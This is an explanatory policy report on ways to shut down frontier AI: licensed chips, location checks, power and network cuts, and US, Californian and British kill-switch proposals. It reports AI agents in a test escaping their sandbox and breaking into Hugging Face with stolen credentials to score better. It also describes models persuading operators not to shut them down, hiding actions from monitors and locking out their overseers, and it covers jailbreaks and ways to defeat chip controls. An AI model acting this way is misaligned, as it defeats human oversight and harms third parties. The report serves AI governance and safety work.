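Neither would stop a model that talks its operators out of using the switch. Biyani and colleagues note that such a model would score as fully compliant in their tests, because it would never receive a request to stop.

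## Shutdown through chips and data centres

One way to keep a kill switch out of a model's reach is to put it in the hardware. Frontier models run on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a large data centre can hold tens of thousands of them. Whoever controls the chips, their electricity or their network connection could stop a model even if the lab refused to help or had lost control of it. Such a shutdown could also interrupt unrelated work, because the chips that run a dangerous model can run other software, such as a hospital's, at other times.

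### A chip that needs a licence to run

In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed operating licences for AI chips. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) compares them to the product licences that unlock commercial software. The scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The chipmaker builds a security module into every high-performance data-centre chip.
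2. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a licence for that particular chip. The licence is a digital message that expires, signed with a secret key so that nobody else can forge it.
3. The module checks that the licence is valid and that the chip's firmware (its built-in software) is genuine and up to date.
4. Before the licence expires, the chip's owner applies for a new one, and the authority grants or refuses it.
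5. If the chip has no valid licence, the module blocks it from operating.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a dead man's switch that stops a chip unless an authority keeps renewing permission. The authority never has to send an "off" signal, which Petrie explains could not reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

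Licensing can be slow to stop a chip. In Petrie's version, each valid licence adds to an allowance that the chip uses up as it computes. If a licence covers three days of continuous work, a chip that has just renewed can run for three more days after the authority decides to stop it. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't disable legitimate users, but a dangerous model would get the same extra time. OpenAI's targets for stopping a run add up to about an hour, so a licence is too slow for an emergency. It is better suited to ending a training run that takes months, or to making smuggled chips useless. However, the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so an authority that could also have the power interrupted wouldn't have to wait.

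A regulator could also attach conditions to a licence. In *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, says a developer might have to reach a certain score on a safety evaluation before the chips would run its model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a computation quota for each chip, which a regulator or treaty body could use to pause AI development after the chips had reached customers.

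#### What exists and what needs hardening

Companies already sell many of the parts needed to shut down AI through its chips. According to CNAS, secure hardware in iPhones blocks unauthorised apps, and Google uses similar features to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes comparable features in Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip at the factory, and the chip checks at start-up that its firmware carries a valid signature. Intel sells a product that unlocks processor features by licence.

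Commercial security features mostly protect a chip's owner from outsiders. But an operating licence may be attacked by the owner, who can take the chip apart in a laboratory. CNAS acknowledges that companies don't typically design these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. For example, an owner might reinstall old firmware that lacks the licence check. The H100 appears to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges it probably too weak, so a secure scheme might require new chips.

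CNAS recommends starting with firmware updates for exported chips. Chipmakers would then make the hardware tamper-evident, so that an inspector could see signs of interference, and would eventually make it tamper-proof. CNAS estimates that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

To resist physical attack, Petrie proposes replacing a single security module with thousands of small security blocks scattered across the chip. Each would control some simple operation that the chip can't do without, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The design exists only on paper, and Ansari classes embedded off-switches as technically plausible but without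 a working prototype.

### Checking where a chip is

A licensing authority that wants to disable smuggled chips has to know which ones have gone missing. One method uses a "landmark" server at a known location, which sends a chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

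Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. The chip also proves its identity cryptographically, so the owner can't have another chip reply in its place. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

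A fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, because its owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the owner may have delayed it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested a version of this method for rented chips that lack a built-in way to prove their identity, and recognised each chip by its physical characteristics instead. It located one newer chip to within 79 kilometres and an older one, whose nearest landmark was farther away, to within 298 kilometres. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that the best accuracy is about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

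*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares timing with other checks that could be in place within about a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate timing highly, although it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They also rate on-site inspections highly, but inspectors can be fooled. In a 2026 case involving the server maker Super Micro, prosecutors alleged that smugglers had put serial-number stickers on non-working replicas to stand in for servers already shipped to China, and that one defendant had posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using timing as a continuous check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

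Ansari describes region locking, which adds remote disabling to a location check. A chip that can't prove it is in an approved place loses some or all of its function. Like other forms of remote disabling, region locking would need hardware that the owner can't tamper with.

### Limiting the links between chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. One proposal would allow fast connections only within an approved group of chips, called a pod, and limit traffic with chips outside it to less than one gigabyte per second. Large training runs would then be slow or impossible without permission, while smaller jobs could continue.

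Developers are learning to train models without fast links. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (weights) on machines spread across continents, at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the methods are improving. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a stolen copy might work well inside one pod. Ansari calls such built-in limits speculative, and found no published analysis of what speed would block frontier training but allow other scientific computing.

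### Cutting the power or the network

A data centre operator can stop both training and inference without any new chips by cutting the electricity. Data centres have batteries that take over when the grid fails, and usually generators that can run for much longer, so a utility that disconnected the site might only start the generators. Somebody has to cut the supply between the backup equipment and the racks that hold the chips.

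A power cut stops the computation, but the model's weights remain in storage, and staff can restart from the last checkpoint when the power returns.

Cutting the network leaves the machines running. Customers lose access and agents can no longer attack outside systems, but a training run that gets all its data from inside the building could continue. Anything an agent has already installed elsewhere, such as the program left on Hugging Face's servers, stays in place, though the agent can no longer send it instructions.

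Both measures can affect unrelated customers, because cloud companies rent machines in the same building to many businesses. An operator that knows which racks are involved can disconnect only those, or it can suspend one customer's account, as cloud providers routinely do. Finding the right machines is harder when the customer hides what it is doing. In cooperative settings, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but Ansari found no systematic tests against people who disguise their work.

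The customer can also move to a provider in another country or to its own machines, where the first operator has no control. Some politicians want governments to be able to order a cut-off themselves, as in a proposed British amendment on data centres.

| Measure | New training run | Model on a known provider's servers | Stolen copy running elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusing chip licences** | Stops when the allowance runs out | Stops when the allowance runs out | Stops only if the chips need licences and the authority can identify them |
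| **Location check alone** | Continues | Continues | Continues, though the check may reveal a missing chip |
| **Limits on linking chips** | Slower or impossible at large scale | Probably continues | Probably continues |
| **Cutting data-centre power** | Stops until somebody restores it | Stops until somebody restores it | Stops only if somebody finds the site and can act there |
| **Cutting the network** | May continue | Continues, but customers can't reach it | Same, if somebody finds the site |

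A stolen copy of a model is the hardest case for every measure. A thief could rent properly licensed chips under a false name, and the licensing authority would have no reason to refuse renewal. Refusing all renewals worldwide would stop the copy from running on licensed chips, but it would also stop everything else that runs on them.

### Objections to a switch in the chip

Nvidia, whose GPUs dominate AI computing, rejected built-in kill switches in August 2025. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reported that China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* said that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes David Reber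 Jr., the chief security officer, calling such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, since few foreign customers would want a chip that another government could disable. But a switch would indeed be a target, and a model as good at hacking as Astra could attack it. CNAS replies that a licence needn't be a secret back door, because buyers would know about it. Telling buyers answers the complaint about secrecy but doesn't make the switch secure.

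The switch's design affects what an attacker can do. With Petrie's dead man's switch, a thief who steals the signing key can keep chips running but can't turn anyone's chips off. To do that, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or block renewals until the allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping backup keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign. These are sensible defences for the keys, but a flaw in the hardware would be harder to fix. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that individual researchers on low budgets have repeatedly got around leading companies' hardware security, and that repairing a bad design could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

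#### Who would hold the power

Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political, because many states would refuse to let another state switch off their computers. The usual answer is to share control among governments. However, a single government can shut the chips down if renewals require unanimous approval, or keep a dangerous system running if shutdowns do. Requiring a majority avoids both problems, though it could still take too long in an emergency.

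#### Chips without the switch

Older chips would keep working without a licence. According to the estimate Ansari reports, the new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. Even if chipmakers had started in January 2024, the new chips would not have been widespread enough until between mid-2029 and early 2032. Old chips would gradually become less useful for training the largest models, but they could still run a stolen one.

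Shutdown through chips is also harder if countries outside the US and its allies can make competitive ones. CNAS argues that only a few allied countries would have to cooperate, because they control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. That argument was reasonable in 2024, but it weakens as other countries catch up.

#### Other services on the same hardware

Nvidia points out in its post that its GPUs are also in MRI scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. CNAS would apply licences mainly to specialised data-centre chips, which would exclude most of these devices. But a hospital that rents computing from a cloud provider could still lose access. The RAND Corporation has proposed reducing an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it. This wouldn't help the hospital much, since a job that normally takes an hour would take about four days.

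### Chip-security bills in the United States

Nvidia has moved further on tracking chips than on disabling them. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where those chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it collects server data on a read-only basis, so it isn't a kill switch. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

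In March, a trade association that includes Nvidia had publicly called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this or put it in writing, though its November announcement makes Foster's account easier to believe.

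The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March. That version did not require companies to install tracking technology or remote shut-off, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) noted. It gave the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and periodic audits could count as one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that smugglers can prepare for an inspection if they know when it is coming. The alleged deception in the Super Micro case supports that concern.

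Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed people familiar with the talks as saying that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The final text had not yet appeared. The package is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

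As reported, none of the three would let anyone switch off a chip. In 2025, Foster planned a bill that would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. He now plans to return to the idea in 2027 with a bill that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting, which would be much closer to the CNAS proposal.

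## Laws that would let governments order a shutdown

Politicians in the United States and Britain have also proposed letting officials order a lab to stop a model, which none of those chip bills would do. Most of these proposals target the company that runs the model, not its hardware. None had become law by early December 2026.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident.

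The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it does not pass, he will have more influence over the next attempt, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

#### Which companies it covers

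The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), defines a covered system by its cost. Developing it must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it meets three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to third parties, for instance through a hosted service.
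- Together with its affiliates, it took at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

The revenue condition is hard to apply because the money must come from "such technology", which is ambiguous. If the phrase means one particular model, a new model would have earned nothing in the previous year, so the most capable systems would escape the law when they first went on sale. If it means all of a company's covered models together, an established lab would stay covered whenever it launched another. The sponsors presumably intended the second meaning.

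The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, could clarify which companies and systems the law covers. It would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

The definition depends on who operates a system, so it could also cover a cloud company that sells access to another lab's model. It might not cover a developer that only publishes its model's weights, since that developer hosts nothing. CISA would have to consider how a company releases its weights, but an order to the original developer could not stop the copies that other people run.

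#### What a company would have to be able to do

CISA would have to require every covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky or unlawful, or that break the terms of service;
- shut the system down.

The bill doesn't define "shut down" or mention training. Stopping inference would in practice halt a reinforcement learning run, but other kinds of training could continue.

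CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures when there is evidence of a credible risk, though the final rules might not include them. These measures could include slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

The larger weakness is that nobody would have to prove the switch works. The bill sets no time limit for a shutdown and requires no drills. CISA would publish shutdown standards, but following them would be voluntary. Another clause excuses any violation that results from a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this clause would let a company whose switch failed in an emergency avoid a penalty by repairing it in that time.

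#### How an order would work

1. The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then concludes that a covered incident has taken place.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, up to a full shutdown.
3. "As soon as practicable", the company preserves the model's weights and operating records, tells users about the order, and confirms that it has complied.
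4. CISA checks this through an audit, an inspection or a forensic review, and the Secretary reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The check in the fourth step may be the most useful part. In July, after identifying its agents as the intruders, OpenAI took nine days to shut down the last checkpoint it has reported. An inspector might have made the search quicker or more thorough. Preserving the weights also matters for the investigation, because researchers can't rerun a deleted model.

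A company that broke the general rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The higher penalty comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company whose model earned more than that would lose more revenue by obeying a full shutdown than it would pay in fines. But the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, and the company could not as easily treat a judge's order as a business expense.

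The bill includes no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one.

#### An incident has to come first

The Secretary's power depends on something having already gone wrong. The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
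- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Some supporters have described a broader power than the bill would grant. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, a credible risk would not be enough for an order.

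The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because three of the four kinds of incident require no injury or damage. If a deployed model hid its actions from the monitors, the Secretary could act before anybody was hurt. But the Secretary could not issue an order over test results showing that a model could help someone build a weapon, or over a newly discovered jailbreak. The June order on Claude Fable 5 followed a report of a jailbreak, so the new power would probably not have covered it, although Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to that case as well.

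### Whether the Act would have reached the Hugging Face incident

Lieu's office also says the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, but the drafting stamp on the text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The wording also fits the incident poorly, because a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a test.

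It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the main model involved, which OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. The text is less clear, because that condition appears in the definition of a covered company, while the definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of computing. OpenAI was already selling other models, so it might have counted as a covered company with duties over its unreleased model too. However, the company definition repeatedly uses the phrase "such technology", which suggests that a company must be able to stop only the systems it sells.

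Even if the model was covered, OpenAI could have argued that no covered incident took place. ExploitGym was structured testing in any ordinary sense, and the agents broke into Hugging Face to do better on it. The bill repeats the exclusion for testing in its definition of loss of control, so its drafters evidently intended it. OpenAI could also have argued that the agents were pursuing the goal it had set them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made much the same point in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), describing "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it".

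The government could have replied that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, but Hugging Face's production systems were real, and OpenAI didn't control them. OpenAI had also never intended the agents to use other people's credentials to look for answers, so their goal had departed from the one it set.

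The government's reading makes better policy. The exclusion is presumably meant to let labs provoke bad behaviour in tests without having to report every failure or risk a shutdown, and that purpose doesn't require protecting an attack on another company. But OpenAI's reading fits the bill's wording slightly better, because "other structured testing" is a separate, undefined category, and the bill doesn't require it to take place in a controlled environment. The Secretary would have had to issue an emergency order based on a contested interpretation.

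CISA couldn't remove the doubt by writing a rule. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that the agency would decide which incidents the bill covers, but the bill's text lets it update only the definitions of companies and systems. Congress would have to change the exclusion, perhaps by limiting it to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

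#### Whether an order would have come in time

Even on the government's reading, an order would have come too late to prevent the break-in. The agents were active on Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July, and OpenAI connected them to the attack on 20 July. The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August. By then it had shut down the last known checkpoint. The government would have learned of the incident sooner from OpenAI's public statement on 21 July, but OpenAI had begun stopping the runs two days earlier.

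The duty to maintain a switch wouldn't have changed much either. OpenAI could already have stopped the test in June, but its on-call staff advised that there was no need.

### California's second attempt

In 2024, two years before the federal bill, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to maintain the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The bill's definition of a full shutdown included stopping a model's training, so the requirement would have covered unreleased models too. The clause gave no official the power to order a shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

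In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high threshold for what companies must report.

On 18 September 2026, after the summer's breaches, Newsom signed an executive order giving two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a way to require kill switches, an idea he had previously vetoed. The order itself did not require any company to install one.

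#### What the agencies recommended

The agencies' report proposes more than SB 1047 did. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Four outside experts advised on the report, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and law.

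UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Unlike the Secretary under the federal bill, they would not have to wait for an incident. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and withdraw the order once the danger has passed. An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Afterwards, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its guidance.

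CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as one the state would use only if a company refused to contain its system. Developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models, which the federal bill doesn't require.

The agencies want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours. The current rule, reproduced by CounselStack, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after its agents' traffic had brought down an internal service, but it treated the episode as an ordinary security fault. A report within 48 hours would have reached the state by 7 July, three days before the agents found the exposed Hugging Face credentials. A 48-hour deadline would have helped here only if the new rules covered agents that misbehave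 on their developer's own network, and if staff had recognised the episode as such a case.

#### Where the proposal stands

The recommendations have no legal force, and California can't yet order a shutdown. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January if they don't finish in time.

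Congress could weaken the plan without mentioning shutdowns. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of frontier AI, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bar doesn't list shutdown powers, but state officials would depend on audits and reports to know when to use them. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline on 19 November that would let states keep more protective laws, but matching bill text had not appeared a week later. Lieu has said that he would reject a bill that prevented states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

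### The AI Emergency Button Act

The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a shutdown switch. Only the developer could decide to use it.

On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul thought an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools for analysing prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy rejected this because another study could delay action further.

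*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the bill as one of three competing Senate proposals, alongside a safety bill from Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders' plan to ban superintelligence. None had a timetable for a vote.

Kennedy's approach is much like SB 1047's shutdown clause. Both would deal with a company that has no way to stop its model, but not with one that can stop it and doesn't.

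### The British amendment

The proposed British amendment would apply to data centres, so the government could have a model cut off without relying on the company that made it. The British government has rejected the idea of a kill switch.

An order to a data centre has a clear advantage over an order to a lab, because it can work even when the lab has lost control of its model. An op-ed against the American bill, the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Ordering the lab to shut the model down would then achieve nothing, but somebody could still cut the power to the machines.

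Such an order could also cut off the building's other customers, and it would apply only to machines in the country. If a model also ran in American data centres, British users might lose a local service while the model kept running elsewhere.

| Proposal | Who would decide on a shutdown | Latest reported status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** (California, 2024) | The developer, which would have had to keep the means to do it | Vetoed in 2024 |
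| **AI Kill Switch Act** (US House) | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | In committee on 26 November |
| **AI Emergency Button Act** (US Senate) | The developer | Fast-track request blocked on 16 September |
| **California recommendations** | State officials, if the developer can't or won't act | Legislation drafted, not enacted |
| **Data-centre amendment** (Britain) | The government | Government has rejected a kill switch |

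### Who should decide, and on what evidence

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the proposals leave dangerously unclear who orders a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The American proposals do name someone to give the order, but they differ on who it should be.

#### The company or the government

The lab has the best claim to act first because its staff can see what the model is doing and know which servers it runs on. OpenAI can now stop a research job in seconds. A Secretary who must consult two other officials before signing an order will almost always be slower. Thierer considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to deal immediately with a cyber intrusion, and the course of the July incident supports his view.

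But speed doesn't help if the company decides to keep the system running, whether to protect its revenue or because its leaders believe they have the problem under control. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, points out in Lieu's press release that no law currently guarantees that a lab can stop its most powerful systems. A government with the legal power to order a shutdown could overrule a company that misjudged the danger or hoped it would pass.

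Thierer's stronger objection is that officials are more likely to misuse the power than to stop a disaster with it. The federal bill does little to prevent misuse, because one cabinet member would decide whether an incident had occurred and then rule on the company's first appeal. An administration that disliked a lab could take its main product offline for days before a court heard the case. The proportionality requirement and the report to Congress offer some protection, but mostly after the company has been harmed.

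Supporters of a law can fairly reply that the government has already used such a power without any rules written for it. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the June order showed enormous federal power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for when to use it. A statute could supply that standard, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the older power. The AI Kill Switch Act would not stop an administration from using export controls again when it can't show that an incident has occurred.

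California's plan handles this dispute better than the others because the company gets the first chance to act, the state can overrule it, and a court can suspend the state's order. But because several of the largest AI companies are based in California, one state could still interrupt a service used worldwide.

#### How much evidence to require

Officials may act too late if they wait for proof of harm, but acting on a forecast will sometimes mean shutting down a safe model. The federal bill leans towards waiting for proof because it requires an incident to have occurred, though its damage threshold is much lower than the 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses that SB 53 uses to define a catastrophic risk. California's proposal leans towards acting on forecasts and relies on the word "compelling" to prevent hasty orders.

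Under either system, the lab would hold most of the evidence. The federal bill would let the Secretary demand documents and testimony, but a subpoena is slow in an emergency. California would require licensed independent organisations to assess models continuously and give the state their unredacted findings. Officials would then have those findings to compare with the company's account before a crisis began, provided the assessors were independent enough to report bad news about a lab that pays them.

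A model's behaviour may also be ambiguous even when the records are complete. For the third kind of incident in the federal bill, someone must find that a model concealed "a capability, intention, or action". Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of what Claude Mythos 5 believed, even though it had the full transcripts of its own breaches. A Secretary deciding within hours would have less evidence, and would do better to rely on what the model did than on what it seemed to intend.

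#### What a mandate would do to safety work

The bill's supporters expect it to help the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says in the press release that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust a company with more important work if it can stop its agents. Thierer disagrees, because he thinks a legal requirement would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better.

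Thierer's concern would carry more weight if the labs had been competing on shutdown systems before the bill. OpenAI built its 35-second stop only after its agents had attacked another company. But the bill requires so little testing that a company could comply with a switch nobody had ever tried. Requiring companies to demonstrate the switch, as California proposes, would make a false baseline less likely.

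#### The services that would stop too

Critics and supporters agree that a shutdown could hurt people who have nothing to do with the danger. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't require a small medical-software company to build a switch, because it wouldn't meet the thresholds. But if the company's product ran on a covered model, an order against that model would disable the product, so the bill addresses only part of Paul's objection.

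CISA would have to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. But the text's only requirement for an order from the Secretary is that it fit the incident, with no mention of harm to users. The company would tell users about the shutdown after the order, when a hospital might already have lost a system it was using.

Moving dependent services to an earlier version of the model is the most promising of the bill's milder measures. Anthropic already sends some Fable 5 requests to an older model, so the switch is technically possible. It wouldn't always be safe, because an older model from the same lab may have the same fault. The older model may also do the work less well, and a hospital would need to have tested its software on that model before the emergency.

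## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, the US government forced two models offline without using any of these laws. The Commerce Department applied export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within hours no customer could use either model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

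### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale with its filters on, while Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of approved defenders.

In its launch post, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but that UK AISI had made progress towards one. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote the same day that his team had extracted harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). It is unclear whether these findings influenced the government.

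The order came from a different finding. Amazon researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, sells access to its models and belongs with it to the Frontier Model Forum. It promptly told Anthropic about the prompts, according to Fortune (2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

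Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt that they had "proof". On Friday 12 June, they pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that it got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic did not take them down.

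The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost Fable 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### How a ban on foreign users became a worldwide shutdown

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He did not order the company to switch anything off.

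Under the "deemed export" rule in U.S. export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, a group that included some of Anthropic's staff.

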